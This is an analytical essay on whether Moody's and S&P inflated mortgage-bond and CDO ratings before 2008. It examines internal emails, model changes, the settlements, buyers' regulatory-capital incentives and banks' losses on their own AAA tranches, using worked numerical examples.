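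Moody's also departed from its published method of calculating the expected loss of each mortgage bond. From 2001, its analysts used a tool that started with the pool's expected loss and the protection required for AAA, then calculated the lower grades from them by simple arithmetic. Moody's had designed the tool to reproduce the results of the older method, but the tool did not calculate expected loss for any tranche below AAA.

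In October 2006, managers began looking for a way to bring these ratings back into line with the expected-loss standard. Their stated goal was to change the protection on each bond as little as possible. A year later, a senior manager wrote that a colleague's first analysis had put the ratings "4 notches off". The shortcut may have been just a way to save work. Managers may have been protecting business when they sought to limit the effect of replacing it, but they could also have wanted stable ratings.

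### Correlations with little data behind them

Moody's had very little evidence for its first estimates of the correlations between mortgage bonds. It acknowledged in its 2000 methodology paper that it relied on "a priori views" because so few structured securities had defaulted. Witt calls the figures educated guesses based on discussions with analysts. He recalls that Moody's used a default correlation of 14% for two bonds backed by Alt-A or subprime loans.

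Moody's revised its correlations in 2004 and 2005. In March 2004, one of its CDO analysts emailed senior managers, including some working on the revision. The analyst had been consulting banks about correlations for corporate bonds, and warned that Moody's would not get to rate any of those banks' synthetic deals unless it required about as little protection as S&P did. The analyst also warned that higher correlations would make AAA ratings even harder to achieve.

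The working group tested its proposals on four CDOs. According to the Justice Department, two CDOs of RMBS had lower expected losses under the new correlations and models than under the old ones, so they would have needed less protection. The results for a mixed CDO were about the same, and a CDO made from other CDOs appeared riskier. In February 2005, managers noted that the change had apparently made Moody's more competitive, though it was still stricter than S&P.

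In June 2005 Moody's adopted an asset correlation of 27% for subprime bonds issued a year apart. For bonds with a 3.5% chance of default, as in Witt's example, this corresponds to a default correlation of about 7%, half the old figure. But the old model understated the risk of extreme losses because it replaced the real pool with a few independent bonds. The lower correlation therefore did not necessarily make a AAA rating easier to get.

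In Witt's example, the new method was stricter at the AAA level. For a tranche with 22% protection, it gave an expected loss of 0.0087%, compared with 0.0044% under the old model. His example and the firm's own tests concern different pools, so they need not contradict each other. Together they only weakly support the claim that Moody's chose the correlations to win deals. The February 2005 email records that the change helped the firm compete, but not that managers made it for that reason.

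Witt accepts that the correlations were too low, but argues that neither past defaults nor market prices would have justified much higher ones. The extra yield that investors demanded on AAA notes from ABS CDOs fell from more than 60 basis points in 2003 to less than 30 by June 2005. But many investors relied on the agencies' judgement, so this fall is not independent support for Moody's assumptions.

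### Old deals and the downgrades of 2007

An agency that introduces a stricter model also has to decide whether to apply it to bonds it has already rated. Raiter testified that the manager who monitored S&P's existing mortgage ratings refused to use the rating model for this. Senior managers resisted because they worried that re-rating old deals would make ratings less stable and might cost the firm revenue. The concern about stability was legitimate, since investors and regulators wanted stable ratings, but it does not explain how S&P handled the evidence of bad loans it had by early 2007.

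In November 2006 the head of the group that monitored S&P's mortgage ratings sent colleagues a spreadsheet titled "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals that S&P had rated that year, seriously late loans already equalled at least a quarter of the protection beneath the lowest-rated bonds. At a meeting on 7 February 2007, her staff recommended a public warning on junior tranches from about 30 deals and a confidential watch on tranches from about 20 more. According to the agenda, later action would follow once staff had discussed and understood its effect on the structured finance business.

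Five days later, a committee that included staff who rated new mortgage deals issued warnings on only 18 tranches from 11 deals. The head of the monitoring group immediately wrote that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues recalled her regularly complaining that executives were preventing downgrades for fear of losing business. Another manager said he had been told that the executive in charge of structured finance, who was not part of the analytical staff, had decided on small, gradual downgrades.

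The email could mean that she agreed with the committee or that she had accepted a decision she could not change. Her colleagues' accounts of her complaints are second-hand, but the agenda for the February meeting supports their claim that business concerns had entered the process.

On 29 June, after loss estimates had risen sharply, S&P's managers decided to speed up the revision of their criteria and expected large-scale downgrades to follow. On 10 July, S&P announced that it might downgrade 612 classes of subprime RMBS. Until then, it had kept rating CDOs backed by subprime bonds without adjusting its criteria for the expected downgrades. This is hard to explain as model error, at least after 29 June, because the managers expected to downgrade many of the bonds in those CDOs.

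Moody's faced the same problem in September 2007. Eric Kolchinsky, who then ran its ABS CDO ratings, told Witt he had learned that more large downgrades were coming. He feared that his supervisor would make him rate new CDOs that Moody's would have to downgrade immediately. Witt contacted Andy Kimball, the head of credit policy, who at once told the CDO group to account for the expected downgrades. A few weeks later, Moody's moved Kolchinsky to another subsidiary. Witt found the move disturbing but never learned the full reason for it.

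### What the companies admitted

S&P paid half of its $1.375 billion settlement to the federal government and the rest to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The NZ Herald reported that S&P settled without admitting wrongdoing. S&P also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for the company's 2011 downgrade of US debt.

The agreed statement of facts supports a narrower conclusion than the Justice Department drew from it. In the department's announcement, one official said that S&P had admitted facts showing that it misrepresented itself and let the pursuit of profit bias its ratings. In the statement, S&P accepted that commercial considerations had affected the testing and release of its CDO model, and that it had continued to rate CDOs without allowing for expected downgrades. The statement presents the most serious claims about blocked downgrades as the recollections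 of particular employees.

Moody's paid a federal civil penalty of $437.5 million and another $426.3 million to 21 states and the District of Columbia. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, it acknowledged the statement of facts, and the parties noted that they had settled without a trial. Moody's (2017) told investors that the settlement contained no admission of liability and no finding that the firm had broken the law. It also defended the integrity of its ratings and methods.

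Moody's therefore accepted that it had used a looser AAA standard than the one it published and had not told the general market. It did not admit to loosening the standard to win business, although the minutes it acknowledged cover the commercial problem as well as the technical one.

### Quoted emails and the case for the defence

The best-known message is from April 2007, when one S&P analyst told another in an online chat that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". According to the SEC, which quoted the exchange in 2008, the analyst was complaining that the model missed half of the deal's risk. The remark is evidence that at least one analyst thought S&P would rate almost any deal. It does not establish why the model was inadequate or whether anyone changed a rating to please the issuer.

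In another email, from December 2006, an S&P employee discussing CDOs made from tranches of other CDOs hoped that colleagues would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The mass downgrades began seven months later. The employee evidently thought the market was fragile, but the remark was sarcastic, not a forecast, and had no recorded effect on S&P's models.

In October 2007, Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, warned his board that some markets penalized accurate ratings, because issuers hired whichever agency required the least protection for the highest grade. The Senate exhibits include a memo that the firm's chief risk officer wrote that month on the credit policy problems the crisis had exposed. A managing director wrote the same month that Moody's had to both win business and protect the quality of its ratings, and that the firm mostly left managers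 like him to resolve the conflict between the two.

These warnings came after the downgrades had begun, so they are better evidence that senior staff understood the conflict than that the conflict had determined any particular rating. By Witt's account, the warnings also did not immediately change the firm's priorities. He describes a meeting in October or November 2007 that opened with a long discussion of profit margins. When a manager then asked what Moody's was doing to restore its reputation, the chief executive seemed surprised by the question.

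The Senate exhibits also show S&P staff defending their standards. In June 2005, during a dispute over a mortgage deal, someone had evidently been asking for changes to the criteria. One employee insisted that the criteria were not negotiable and wrote that changing them to "get the deal" would put the whole firm at risk.

Investigators chose these messages from millions, and they chose the most embarrassing. Witt complains that reporters did the same. A 2008 Bloomberg article presented his August 2004 paper as the start of a race to lower standards. Witt replies that Moody's did not use the paper's method to rate ABS CDOs, and that the method would have made their AAA ratings stricter. The article also quoted S&P emails from the week after the paper, which he says were about commercial property and unrelated to his work.

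He is probably right about the paper, but one of S&P's emails from that month is damaging even without it. The sender wanted to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of "the ongoing threat of losing deals". Such messages are few, but that is only weak evidence that commercial pressure was rare, because people seldom write down motives that would embarrass them.

Witt's broader defence is that Moody's, like almost everyone else, failed to foresee a national fall in house prices. He understood that he was to get the ratings right first and maximize profit second, and that he was allowed to lose market share if he could explain why Moody's was right. But he does not know whether competition led senior managers to favour shareholders over investors, and he thinks they spent far too little on getting ratings right.

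Witt and Raiter largely agree about the shortage of staff and research money. They disagree about the models, but they worked at different agencies and on different products, so both could be right. Raiter retired in 2005 and Witt left the CDO group that September, before the agencies rated most of the worst deals.

### Telling a commercial motive from delay, cost or disagreement

One test of commercial pressure is to compare how quickly an agency loosens and tightens its models. Moody's relaxed its AAA limit for some synthetic CDOs four weeks after the memo about competition. It replaced its old CDO model about ten months after Witt's paper was published, though the paper had shown that the model was too lenient for pools of closely related bonds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because changing a limit takes less work than building and testing a new model. The evidence would be more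 convincing if Moody's had also been slow to make simple changes that cost it business.

The agencies' spending can help to distinguish thrift from a commercial preference for lenient ratings. S&P's refusal to fund its mortgage model and Moody's refusal to pay an experienced analyst another $20,000 are both consistent with thrift. Adjusting a finished model to protect market share is inconsistent with thrift because the extra work costs money.

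If disagreements over models were honest, there should be a record of technical arguments, and people who wanted more lenient ratings should sometimes have lost them. Witt lost a technical argument at Moody's, which chose the Gaussian copula over his model. He considered the decision reasonable, and the two models gave similar results. S&P's decision to slow the release of its CDO software is different, because the recorded objection was that clients would take their business elsewhere.

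Witt recalls that Moody's tightened its standards for commercial mortgage securities early in the crisis, although its managers expected to lose business, and that its market share fell from about 75% to 25%. Moody's was therefore willing to give up revenue for a rating it believed in, at least once the market was already in trouble. Before the crisis, Witt says, it was difficult to tighten a method on the basis of fears about the future, because past data were almost always the only evidence that nobody could dispute.

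## Buyers who gained from high ratings

An inflated rating can benefit the buyer of a bond as well as the seller, even if the buyer knows that the bond is riskier than its rating implies. Because regulators relied on ratings before 2008, an inflated rating let an institution buy a bond that the rules would otherwise have barred, or hold less capital against it.

### What a AAA rating was worth to a bank

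Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before creditors do. US banks had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary assets, and a risk weight reduced that amount for safer assets and raised it for riskier ones. From January 2002, the weights for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) were 20% for bonds rated AAA or AA, 50% for A, 100% for BBB and 200% for BB, according to *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2012). A bank with $100 million of these bonds needed $1.6 million of capital if they were rated AAA and $8 million if they were rated BBB.

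Suppose the bonds really deserve BBB. They would yield 6% with that rating and 5.5% with a AAA rating, and the bank pays 5% for its funding. (These three rates are invented for the example.)

| $100 million of the same bonds | Rated BBB | Rated AAA |
|---|---|---|
| Required capital | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| Interest per year | $6 million | $5.5 million |
| Interest per dollar of capital | $0.75 | $3.44 |
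| Income after funding costs | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Income after funding costs, per dollar of capital | $0.125 | $0.31 |

The AAA rating halves the bank's income but multiplies its return on capital by 2.5. If the yield fell to 5.2%, the bank would still earn the same return on capital as with the BBB rating. The issuer also prefers the AAA rating, because it pays less interest.

The bank's creditors carry the extra risk. A 2% loss would use up a quarter of the capital behind the BBB-rated bonds. The same loss would use up all the capital behind the AAA-rated bonds, and creditors would bear the remaining $400,000 of losses, or taxpayers would if the government rescued the bank.

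Inflated ratings did not always save buyers capital. Banks needed the same capital for AA bonds as for AAA, and life insurers needed the same 0.3% for AAA, AA and A. Neither saved capital when an agency gave AAA to a bond that deserved AA, though the higher grade might still have helped them meet investment limits or satisfy clients.

### Calomiris's case against the buyers

Charles Calomiris argues in *The Debasement of Ratings* (2009) that institutional investors were the main source of demand for inflated ratings. High ratings lowered these investors' capital requirements and gave them more freedom to choose investments. They could also make a fund manager look skilful. A manager who buys AA-quality bonds with AAA ratings can show clients a AA return on what appears to be a AAA portfolio.

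Investment managers gained from high ratings, while their clients bore the losses. Managers earned fees that grew with the money they invested in risky assets. A manager who thought mortgage bonds paid too little for their risk should have returned the money to clients, but would then have lost the fees. Calomiris thinks the agencies' optimistic models also gave managers "plausible deniability", since they could blame any losses on a shock that the agencies and competing managers had missed too.

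He distinguishes a generous grading scale from a bad model. Investors can correct for a generous scale if they know that AAA really means AA, but they cannot correct for a model that misidentifies the dangerous pools. He believes the agencies deliberately built bad models because buyers wanted them, which would be motivated model choice on the buyers' behalf.

His best evidence that buyers knew about the generous scale comes from Moody's own figures. As of December 2005, CDO tranches rated Baa (the Moody's equivalent of BBB) had a 20% chance of default over five years, compared with 2% for corporate bonds with the same rating. Anyone who read these figures could see that a Baa rating meant something different for a CDO than for a corporate bond. But the figures are weak evidence about AAA tranches. Many early CDOs had also lost money on assets other than mortgage bonds, so a buyer in 2006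 could honestly have thought that CDOs of mortgage bonds were safer.

Calomiris also points to ratings shopping. In 546 CMBS deals where Moody's and S&P both rated a AAA tranche, S&P rated 19.2% of the lower tranches without Moody's, and Moody's rated 9.9% without S&P. Calomiris infers that issuers dropped the stricter agency and that buyers let them, since buyers could have refused the bonds or paid less for them. However, buyers who trusted the ratings would also have let issuers drop an agency. Griffin and colleagues also found that CDO investors did demand higher yields on AAA notes that S&P had rated and Moody's had not.

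A rating agency executive told Calomiris that after an issuer dropped the agency for being too strict, the agency advised a prominent investor to avoid the deal. The investor ignored the warning, replying, "we have to put our money to work". The story fits the argument, but it is second-hand and comes from someone with an interest in blaming buyers.

Freddie Mac is a better-documented case. In April 2004 one of its risk managers, David Andrukonis, warned a superior against large-scale lending to borrowers without documented incomes. He wrote that the company had called such loans "dangerous" in 1990 and had stopped dealing in them. According to Calomiris, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae began buying securities backed by these loans a few months later. Freddie Mac therefore had a clear internal warning about the loans, but the letter does not show that anyone wanted inflated ratings.

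Calomiris goes too far when he dismisses the issuers' role. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published emails showing pressure from banks that were selling deals. In August 2006, someone at S&P asked in an email, "How many millions does Morgan Stanley pay us in the greater scheme of things?" In March 2007, a Moody's employee reported that Deutsche Bank was resisting a change in loss levels because it had already marketed the deal. These banks may have been passing on what investors wanted. But an issuer also gains from an inflated rating when buyers believe it, so the pressure did not need to start with the buyers.

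### When an agency profits from giving less information

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) explains how regulation can inflate ratings even if buyers understand what the ratings are worth. In its model, a rating gives investors information and determines how regulators treat the bond. If the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency profits more by selling that advantage than by finding out which bonds are safe.

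A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the switch occurs. Half of all bonds are good and half are bad. Buyers value a good bond at $3 more than it costs to fund and a bad one at $10 less. Investigating a bond costs the agency $2, and it can charge fees equal to the whole gain from each AAA rating. The agency can either investigate every bond and rate only the good ones AAA, or rate them all AAA without investigating.

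| Regulatory benefit of a AAA rating | Agency's profit per bond if it investigates | Agency's profit per bond if it rates everything AAA |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$0.50 | −$3.50 |
| $2 | $0.50 | −$1.50 |
| $8 | $3.50 | $4.50 |

Let b be the regulatory benefit, d the loss on a bad bond, c the cost of investigation and g the share of bonds that are good. Rating everything AAA is more profitable than investigating when

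b > d − c/(1 − g)

Here the threshold is 10 − 2/0.5, or $6. If investigation cost $3, it would fall to $4, so complex securities are more vulnerable.

A small regulatory benefit can improve ratings. In the example, the agency would lose money by investigating if there were no benefit, but a $2 benefit makes investigating worthwhile. Opp and colleagues likewise find that rules based on ratings can make ratings more or less informative, but that they always increase the volume of highly rated securities.

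Ratings still carried some information, since Ashcraft and colleagues found that the agencies generally required more protection for pools with worse loans.

*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* tests the effect of the SEC's 1975 decision to recognize only approved rating agencies, which also increased regulators' reliance on ratings. Companies first rated Baa after the decision were 19% more likely to fall below investment grade than those first rated Baa before it. This fits the model, but the decision also protected the approved agencies from new competitors, and the paper attributes the inflated ratings to their market power. Agencies also began charging issuers at around the same time, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

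### Insurers that chose the riskiest bonds in each class

Regulators grouped insurers' bonds into broad classes, so an insurer could take more risk within a class without more capital. *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2012) tested whether insurers did this with corporate bonds. The top class, rated AAA to A, required $0.30 of capital per $100 of bonds, and the next class, rated BBB, required $0.96.

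The researchers compared insurers' holdings with those of pension and mutual funds, which did not face these requirements. Before the crisis, insurers owned 63% of the lowest-yielding quarter of bonds within these classes and 86% of the highest-yielding quarter. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for detailed ratings and how easily the bonds traded.

The higher yields reflected higher risk. Within the top class, bonds with the most expensive default insurance had a 6% chance of falling to a lower class within three months, compared with 1% for those with the cheapest. Insurers with less capital to spare favoured high-yielding bonds more strongly, as did listed insurers with weaker corporate governance. The governance result is based on few firms, but it supports the idea that managers were serving themselves.

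Becker and Ivashina studied corporate bonds. Choosing the riskiest bond with a given rating is also different from asking an agency to inflate a rating. But their study shows that large investors looked beyond ratings and used what they found to take more risk. Investors could use mortgage securities in the same way. Griffin cites Merrill, Nadauld and Strahan (2017), who found that underfunded insurers in particular increased their holdings of private asset-backed securities.

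According to *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022), regulators began a reform in 2009 that changed the capital rules for mortgage securities and CLOs to relieve insurers after the mass downgrades.

### Commercial mortgages and bank-sponsored vehicles

Before 2002, banks had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of investment-grade CMBS, whatever the rating. The new rules cut this requirement by 80% for bonds rated AAA or AA and left it unchanged for BBB. Stanton and Wallace found that yields on AAA and AA CMBS then fell relative to corporate bonds with the same ratings, while yields on lower-rated CMBS did not. Buyers apparently accepted lower yields on the AAA and AA bonds because they had to hold less capital against them.

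Agencies also upgraded CMBS to AA or AAA faster than comparable RMBS, for which Stanton and Wallace report no change in capital rules. By 2007 about 95% of outstanding CMBS had one of the top two ratings, up from 86% in 1998. The loans had changed little, but the agencies had steadily reduced the protection they required beneath the bonds. If deals from 2005 had kept the protection levels of 2000, the senior bonds in most of them would have lost nothing. An and colleagues also argue, in *What is subordination about*, that credit risk alone does not explain the protection in CMBS.

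Professional institutions held about 90% of CMBS, so naive buyers are a less likely explanation than in the RMBS market. But the decline in protection began in the 1990s, so the 2002 rule cannot explain all of it. Commercial banks held only 8.5% of CMBS in 2007. Insurers held half, and their capital charge for AAA bonds did not change in 2002. However, insurers had long had reason to prefer highly rated securities to the underlying loans, because the loans required more than seven times as much capital. The agencies might also have honestly concluded from years of low losses that their early standards were too strict.

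Banks also avoided capital requirements by moving assets into conduits, separate vehicles that bought long-term assets with short-term debt. Griffin summarizes work by Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), who found that banks used $1.3 trillion of conduits this way. At the ordinary 8% rate, the banks would have needed $104 billion of capital for those assets. When the assets fell in value, the sponsors bore an estimated $68 billion to $204 billion of losses. The conduits are strong evidence that banks wanted to hold less capital, but only indirect evidence that they wanted inflated ratings, because banks lowered their capital requirements by keeping the assets off their balance sheets.

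### Buyers who did not know

If every buyer had understood the risks, yields should have been higher on deals with worse loans. Studies that Griffin reviews found that yields were not higher on deals with more undisclosed second mortgages or inflated appraisals, and that yields on AAA bonds did not reflect disagreements between agencies. Jiang, Wang and Wang (2018) found that issuers who employed more former rating agency staff got more inflated ratings, and that AAA investors did not allow for this. Yields on lower-rated tranches helped predict performance, which suggests that their buyers looked more closely.

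Griffin also argues that the extra 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of yield on mortgage securities and CDOs was far too small for the risk, but this argument is less conclusive. Over seven years, an extra 0.5 points a year adds up to 3.5% of principal, enough to cover a 6% chance of losing 55%, the average loss on senior AAA tranches of ABS CDOs. A buyer who accepted Bank B's 5% chance of a housing meltdown might have considered an extra 0.5 points adequate. An extra 0.1 points would cover only about a 1% chance of the same loss.

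The lack of any difference between honest and misreported deals is better evidence that buyers were ignorant. A manager who bears none of the losses might ignore a known risk, but most buyers could not have known which loans were misreported, because underwriters did not share the results of their loan checks. Investors could read about the agencies' assumptions about house prices, so an investor could have known that the models were optimistic and still have been deceived about the loans.

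Moody's did not tell the general market that it had loosened its AAA standard, which suggests that some buyers did not want looser ratings. However, buyers who wanted looser ratings to save capital would also have needed regulators to keep trusting the ratings, so the secrecy could have helped them too.

### How both kinds of buyer could coexist

Many kinds of investors owned AAA mortgage securities. Griffin cites incomplete figures showing that banks held 22.4%, overseas investors 21.7%, and insurers and money managers 10.7% each. He also reports that less experienced mutual fund managers held more of the unusual securitizations, especially if their past losses were smaller. These managers may simply have believed the ratings.

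In the earlier example, a bank that knew the bonds deserved BBB would accept any yield above 5.2% if they were rated AAA. A pension fund that trusted the rating might accept 5.5%, the usual yield on AAA bonds. An informed investor with no capital requirement would demand 6%. At 5.5%, the bank and the pension fund would buy, the informed investor would not, and nobody could tell from the yield that the bonds deserved BBB.

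The same division can exist within one institution. Calomiris's argument about managers who want to look skilful works only if their clients take AAA ratings at face value. In his theory, then, the ratings deceive the clients, even if they don't deceive the managers who choose the bonds.

If investors paid for ratings, the pension fund in the example would want an accurate one, but the bank would still want AAA. The regulatory benefit in Opp and colleagues' model would also remain, since an agency could charge the buyer for it instead of the issuer. Who pays can still matter, because S&P's corporate ratings rose relative to Moody's after issuers began paying S&P in 1974. Calomiris therefore goes too far in concluding that making investors pay would probably not improve ratings at all. But agencies paid by investors would still have large clients who profit from high ratings. Removing ratings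 from capital rules would weaken the bank's motive, but not the motive of a manager whose clients trust a AAA rating.

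## Banks that lost money on their own AAA tranches

Banks that created mortgage securities also kept many of the AAA tranches, and some lost so much money that they failed or needed a rescue. Their losses are the basis of a common defence of the ratings:

1. The best-informed firms kept AAA tranches.
2. They would not have knowingly kept bad assets.
3. They therefore believed the ratings.
4. The ratings were therefore honest mistakes.

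### Insiders who lost and outsiders who won

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) use the losses to argue against the popular view that bankers knowingly sold bad mortgages to naive investors. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, including Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, both packaged subprime loans into securities and owned companies that made the loans. If the popular view were right, the firms closest to the mortgage business should have lost the least. Bear Stearns executives had also put their own money into two of the firm's hedge funds, which lost enormous sums on subprime securities in 2007.

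Citigroup wrote down $18 billion in the last quarter of 2007. *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) attributes all but $1 billion of this directly or indirectly to highly rated tranches.

The insurer AIG did not own the CDO tranches it had sold credit default swaps on, but it lost money when they fell in value. The US government rescued it in September 2008. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) quotes Joseph Cassano of AIG's financial products unit, who told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine a reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose even $1 on the swaps. He may have believed it, but he also had good reason to sound confident, because he was speaking to investors a month after the first mass downgrades.

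The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities, although he had never traded mortgages. His team noticed that house prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation between 1975 and 2000, and by more than 7% a year over the next five years. Michael Burry, who had trained as a doctor, made almost $1 billion for his fund after reading the prospectuses of mortgage deals.

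These cases support the claim that most insiders did not expect the crash, but they also suggest that people could have expected it, since Paulson and Burry did so using public information.

### Optimism about house prices

Foote and colleagues attribute the losses to a shared belief that house prices would keep rising. Investors had plenty of information. Issuers published monthly data on every loan in a pool, and investors could use commercial software to calculate what each tranche would receive in a given scenario. Bank analysts knew roughly what a crash would cost but thought one was unlikely. In August 2005, three years before it went bankrupt, Lehman Brothers gave a housing meltdown only a 5% chance.

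A bank that shared Lehman's optimism about house prices could have kept AAA tranches of CDOs made of BBB mortgage bonds because it expected to make money on them, without believing that the ratings were right. Even Lehman's 5% was far too high for a AAA rating on such a CDO.

### How securitization employees bought their own homes

Cheng and colleagues looked for evidence of what people in the business believed when their own money was at stake. They sampled 400 mid-level managers who issued or invested in mortgage securities, drawing the names from the attendance list of a large industry conference in early 2006 and oversampling the firms most closely associated with the crisis. They then traced the managers' home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010 through public property records.

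The two comparison groups had 400 people each. One was made up of equity analysts who worked at similar firms and also received large bonuses, but did not cover homebuilders. The other was made up of lawyers of similar age and location who did not specialize in property. If the securitization managers had foreseen a crash, they would probably have sold homes before it, or at least not bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones.

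| | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010, compared with keeping the original homes | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The managers did not sell early, and they bought more than either comparison group. The gap with the equity analysts was widest in 2005, and it was wider in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York. After adjusting for age, Cheng and colleagues found that trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the equity analysts. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

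Managers who sold mortgage securities did about six points worse than those who invested in them, which counts against the theory that the sellers knew a crash was coming. The sellers also borrowed about the same share of the purchase price as the investors, so they do not seem to have been shifting the risk of a crash to their lenders.

Rising pay could explain some of the purchases. The managers' average income when they bought a home rose by about 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the equity analysts. But managers who expected a crash should also have expected their bonuses to end, and there is no clear sign that they bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes. The study had no data on their other investments, some of which might have protected them from a crash.

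Even so, buying a house is weak evidence that someone believes a AAA rating. Suppose a manager thinks that house prices have an 80% chance of rising by 10% and a 20% chance of falling by 30%. The expected gain is 2%, so buying a house could still make sense. But if the senior AAA tranches of ABS CDOs would lose 55% in that crash, as they eventually did on average, their expected loss is 11%, which is 2,000 times the ten-year expected loss that Moody's allowed for a AAA rating. The home purchases are therefore good evidence that the managers did not expect a crash, but weak evidence that they thought one was almost impossible.

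In an earlier draft of the same study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did with theirs. The result was preliminary, but it suggests that some well-informed people outside the banks judged the housing market better.

### Why some banks held far more than others

Belief in the ratings was probably not enough to make banks hold these tranches, since most banks held few of them. Erel and colleagues estimated how many tranches rated A or higher US bank holding companies owned between 2002 and 2008. The median bank held less than 0.2% of its assets in them. Banks with large trading portfolios held an average of 6.6% at the end of 2006, including tranches in off-balance-sheet vehicles. Citigroup held 10.7%, or about $201 billion.

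The best predictor of a bank's holdings of highly rated tranches was whether it created securitizations itself. A bank that built these securities knew them well and may have felt more comfortable owning them. It may also have kept some of the senior tranches as marketing, to reassure buyers of the rest. Keeping only the bottom tranche would not have reassured them, because that tranche gains value when defaults are more likely to happen together, while the senior tranches lose value. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz favoured the marketing explanation in an earlier version of the paper, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (2011). A bank that kept tranches for this reason probably thought them fairly safe, but it might also have accepted some risk of loss to sell the rest.

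Banks also held tranches that they had not yet sold, and may have been stuck with them when buyers disappeared in 2007. In that case, holding a tranche would not show that a bank believed in it. This cannot fully explain Citigroup's holdings, because it already had its $201 billion at the end of 2006, before buyers disappeared. However, that total covers many kinds of securities, some of which could have been ordinary inventory awaiting sale.

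Capital rules gave banks another reason to hold AAA tranches, whatever they thought of the ratings. Erel and colleagues reject the simplest version of this explanation because banks under the same rules held very different amounts, but they accept that the rules may have mattered more to banks that created securitizations. They also found that holdings did not increase with size among large banks, though they might have if the largest were counting on a government rescue.

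The role of bankers' pay is harder to assess. Suppose a bank creates a $1 billion CDO and can sell everything except the $600 million senior tranche. If it keeps that tranche, it earns a $10 million fee. Its CDO team thinks there is a 5% chance that the tranche will lose half its value, an expected loss of $15 million. Ignoring interest, the bank should abandon the deal. But suppose the team immediately receives a tenth of the fee as a bonus, and keeps that $1 million even if the tranche later fails. The team could then complete the deal knowing that it leaves the bank with a bad asset.

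Erel and colleagues found no evidence that banks with larger holdings gave their top executives worse incentives. They could not test this for traders because data on traders' pay were not available. They also had to exclude investment banks such as Merrill Lynch, which were not required to report their holdings consistently before the crisis.

### Different knowledge inside one bank

Employees of the same bank did not all know or believe the same things. At UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB subprime bonds, while the bank was issuing ABS CDOs made from such bonds and investing heavily in them. Foote and colleagues suggest that people who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or may have been ignored. They conclude that the important failures of information and incentives may have been between "different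 floors of the same Wall Street firm".

The UBS example makes a bank's losses weaker evidence of what the bank believed. The losses show that the people who chose to hold the tranches were mistaken or did not care, but others with relevant knowledge may have disagreed with the decision.

Some firms also bet against mortgages. Goldman Sachs did so in 2007, according to the Senate subcommittee's 2011 report. That year Goldman also arranged a CDO called Abacus, in which Paulson bet against the bonds and two European banks took the other side. The SEC later accused Goldman of failing to disclose properly that Paulson had helped to choose the bonds. These bets are evidence that informed firms disagreed by 2007. They are weaker evidence of disagreement in 2005 and 2006, when the agencies rated many of the worst deals, because the prices of BBB subprime bonds had already fallen sharply by early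 2007.

### Standard and Poor's and the second opinion

Standard & Poor's (2013) defended itself on 4 February, after learning that the Justice Department planned to sue over its 2007 CDO ratings. It said it had reviewed the same subprime data as the rest of the market, and that "virtually everyone" had failed to predict how bad the crash would be. It quoted a former SEC chairman, David Ruder, who had told Congress that banks, insurers and regulators had all missed it.

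S&P also pointed to its own warnings. It had downgraded 400 RMBS ratings in 2006, more than in any earlier year, and taken 637 negative actions on 2006 subprime ratings between February and July 2007. These figures are some evidence that S&P did not ignore the problem. But they also show that it knew of trouble while it was still rating new CDOs, so by then others' failure to predict the crash was a weaker excuse.

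A widespread mistake can still be negligent. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes this objection to Foote, Gerardi and Willen's paper, arguing that other investors' errors do not absolve mortgage regulators. The same objection applies to rating agencies, which sold their judgement of credit risk.

Standard & Poor's added that every CDO the Justice Department had cited to it had "independently" received the same rating from another agency. A matching opinion is good evidence only if the second agency might have disagreed. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that S&P rated a CDO honestly. A second agency with no stake in the deal would agree with an honest rating 90% of the time and with an inflated one 30% of the time. If it agrees, the chance that S&P was honest rises to

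0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If the second agency copies S&P, its rating will match whether or not S&P was honest. The match therefore adds no information, and the chance that S&P was honest stays at 50%.

This evidence is weaker because the agencies' published ratings do not seem to have been fully independent. Each agency made larger upward adjustments when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The same issuer also paid both agencies, so the same conflict of interest could have affected both. And if a deal could not go ahead without two AAA ratings, buyers would never have seen the cases in which the second agency refused to give one.

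### From the bankers' beliefs to the raters' motives

Rating agencies, not the bankers who kept AAA tranches, set the ratings. An agency collected a fee for rating a deal and lost no principal when the bonds failed, so the argument that nobody would knowingly keep a bad asset does not apply to it. An agency did risk its reputation, but that damage would come more slowly than a loss of principal. Cheng and colleagues studied people who issued or bought securities, not rating analysts, so their results do not directly show what the analysts believed.

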